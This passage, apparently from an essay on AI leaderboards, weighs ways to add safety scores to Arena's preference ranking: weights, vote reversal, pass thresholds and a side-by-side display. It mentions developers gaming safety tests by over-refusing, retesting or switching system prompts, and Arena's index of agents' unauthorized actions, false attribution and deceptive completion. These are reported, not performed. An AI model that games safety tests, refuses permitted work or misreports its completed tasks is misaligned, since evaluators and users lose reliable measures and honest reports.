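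Developers could raise their safety scores by training on the test prompts, or by refusing more if the tests didn't also penalize over-refusal. If safety made up 25% of the ranking, one point of preference would count as much as three points of safety, so a developer might still do best by optimizing for votes. The operator would also have to retest each model whenever its safeguards changed.

Evaluators can also use safety scores to change individual votes instead of final ratings. Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote whenever that clinician had scored the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the ratings. Judging by their figures for the two criteria, this affected at most about 6% of the votes, yet they report a material change in the ranking. Their method needs no weight for safety, because safety scores always override a conflicting vote. But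 it depends on voters scoring honestly, and it does nothing when both answers are equally dangerous.

### Listing only models that pass

The operator could also leave the ratings unchanged and refuse to list a model that fails a safety test. Arena's April 2026 listing policy has several conditions, such as public availability and continued access for 30 days after launch, but none concerns safety.

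With the invented models, a minimum safety score of 30 would admit all three, and Eager would rank first. A minimum of 60 would remove Eager and put Steady first, and a minimum of 75 would leave only Strict. The threshold can thus affect the ranking as much as the weight does.

Once a model meets the safety threshold, only votes affect its rank. If the threshold is 60, Strict gets no credit for scoring 95, and its developer could give up 35 points of safety to win more votes. A threshold would keep the least safe models off the list, but it would give developers no reason to stay far above it.

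Luck matters most when a model's true refusal rate is close to the passing threshold. Suppose a model must refuse at least 90% of 150 harmful prompts to pass, and its true refusal rate is 88%. It would pass about one time in four. With five attempts, each on fresh prompts, it would pass at least once nearly 80% of the time. The operator would therefore have to limit retests as well as keep the prompts secret. The operator would also have to use the same system prompt in the safety test and in battles. Otherwise a developer could pass the test with strict instructions and then compete with permissive ones.

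This design makes most sense for severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, because few people would want a model's popularity with voters to make up for that. But removing a model would deprive the public of information about it. A warning beside the score would avoid that, and Arena already marks some scores as "preliminary".

### Should harm affect the rank?

Li and colleagues favor including safety because leaderboards influence how developers build models, and most leaderboards reward capability while neglecting safety. LMArena has made a similar claim, telling visitors that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. This influence has not been shown to extend to refusals.

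If a ranking does steer development, leaving safety out isn't neutral. It sets w to zero in the weighted formula, so Eager wins. Neither Li and colleagues nor LMArena makes this argument, but it follows from what they say.

One argument against including harmlessness is that a preference ranking should measure preference. A list of the fastest cars doesn't rate their brakes, and that is a fault only if buyers mistake it for a list of the best cars. This is a reasonable defense of the votes themselves, but it is less convincing when an operator presents its ranking as a guide to building better AI.

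The arena's leaders gave a version of this defense in a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *In the Arena*. Anastasios Angelopoulos said that they tried to describe human biases without judging them. Asked about making style control the default, he replied, "why should our opinion be the one?" and suggested that the community might decide. Someone else objected that having no opinion is also an opinion. Angelopoulos was talking about style, but his question applies even more to harm, where a mistaken judgment can have much more serious consequences.

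He also said that the arena claims to represent only "the people that come and vote", not the world. That is a good reason to doubt that its operators have a mandate to set a safety weight for everyone. Polling visitors wouldn't solve this, because they are the same people who leave out the flatmate when they vote.

The operators have nevertheless made some choices of this kind. They made style control the default in 2025 and chose the 25% weight for factuality themselves. Arena offers the factuality ranking as an option that users must switch on, which is a fair compromise, and it could offer a harm ranking the same way. If users could also change the weight, they would see how much the ranking depends on it.

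Another objection is that a single number hides the tradeoff. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it interacted but 12th for trust, ethics and safety. A single safety score can also hide large differences between subjects. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians scored answers as harmful 31.2% of the time in pathology and 1.4% of the time in reproductive health. The cases also differed between the two fields, but a hospital choosing a model for its pathologists would learn little from the average.

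Singh and colleagues warn that developers who rely too much on one leaderboard may learn to do well on it without making real progress. Adding safety to the same score wouldn't prevent that, and could give developers a reason to train for the safety tests too.

These objections count against a merged default rank, but not against showing the preference and harmlessness results side by side. The preference ranking would then still measure only preference, and readers could easily spot a popular but dangerous model. This would put less pressure on developers than a merged rank, since they could still advertise only their place in the vote, but more than a separate page that few people visit.

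Arena has chosen to measure safety in a separate ranking, the Alignment Index, which it launched on October 8, 2026. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes the index as a measure of safety and alignment in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The index checks real sessions for unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. These are mostly ways for an agent to fail or mislead its user. An agent that wrote a convincing phishing email might still score well on all three, because its user had asked for the email.
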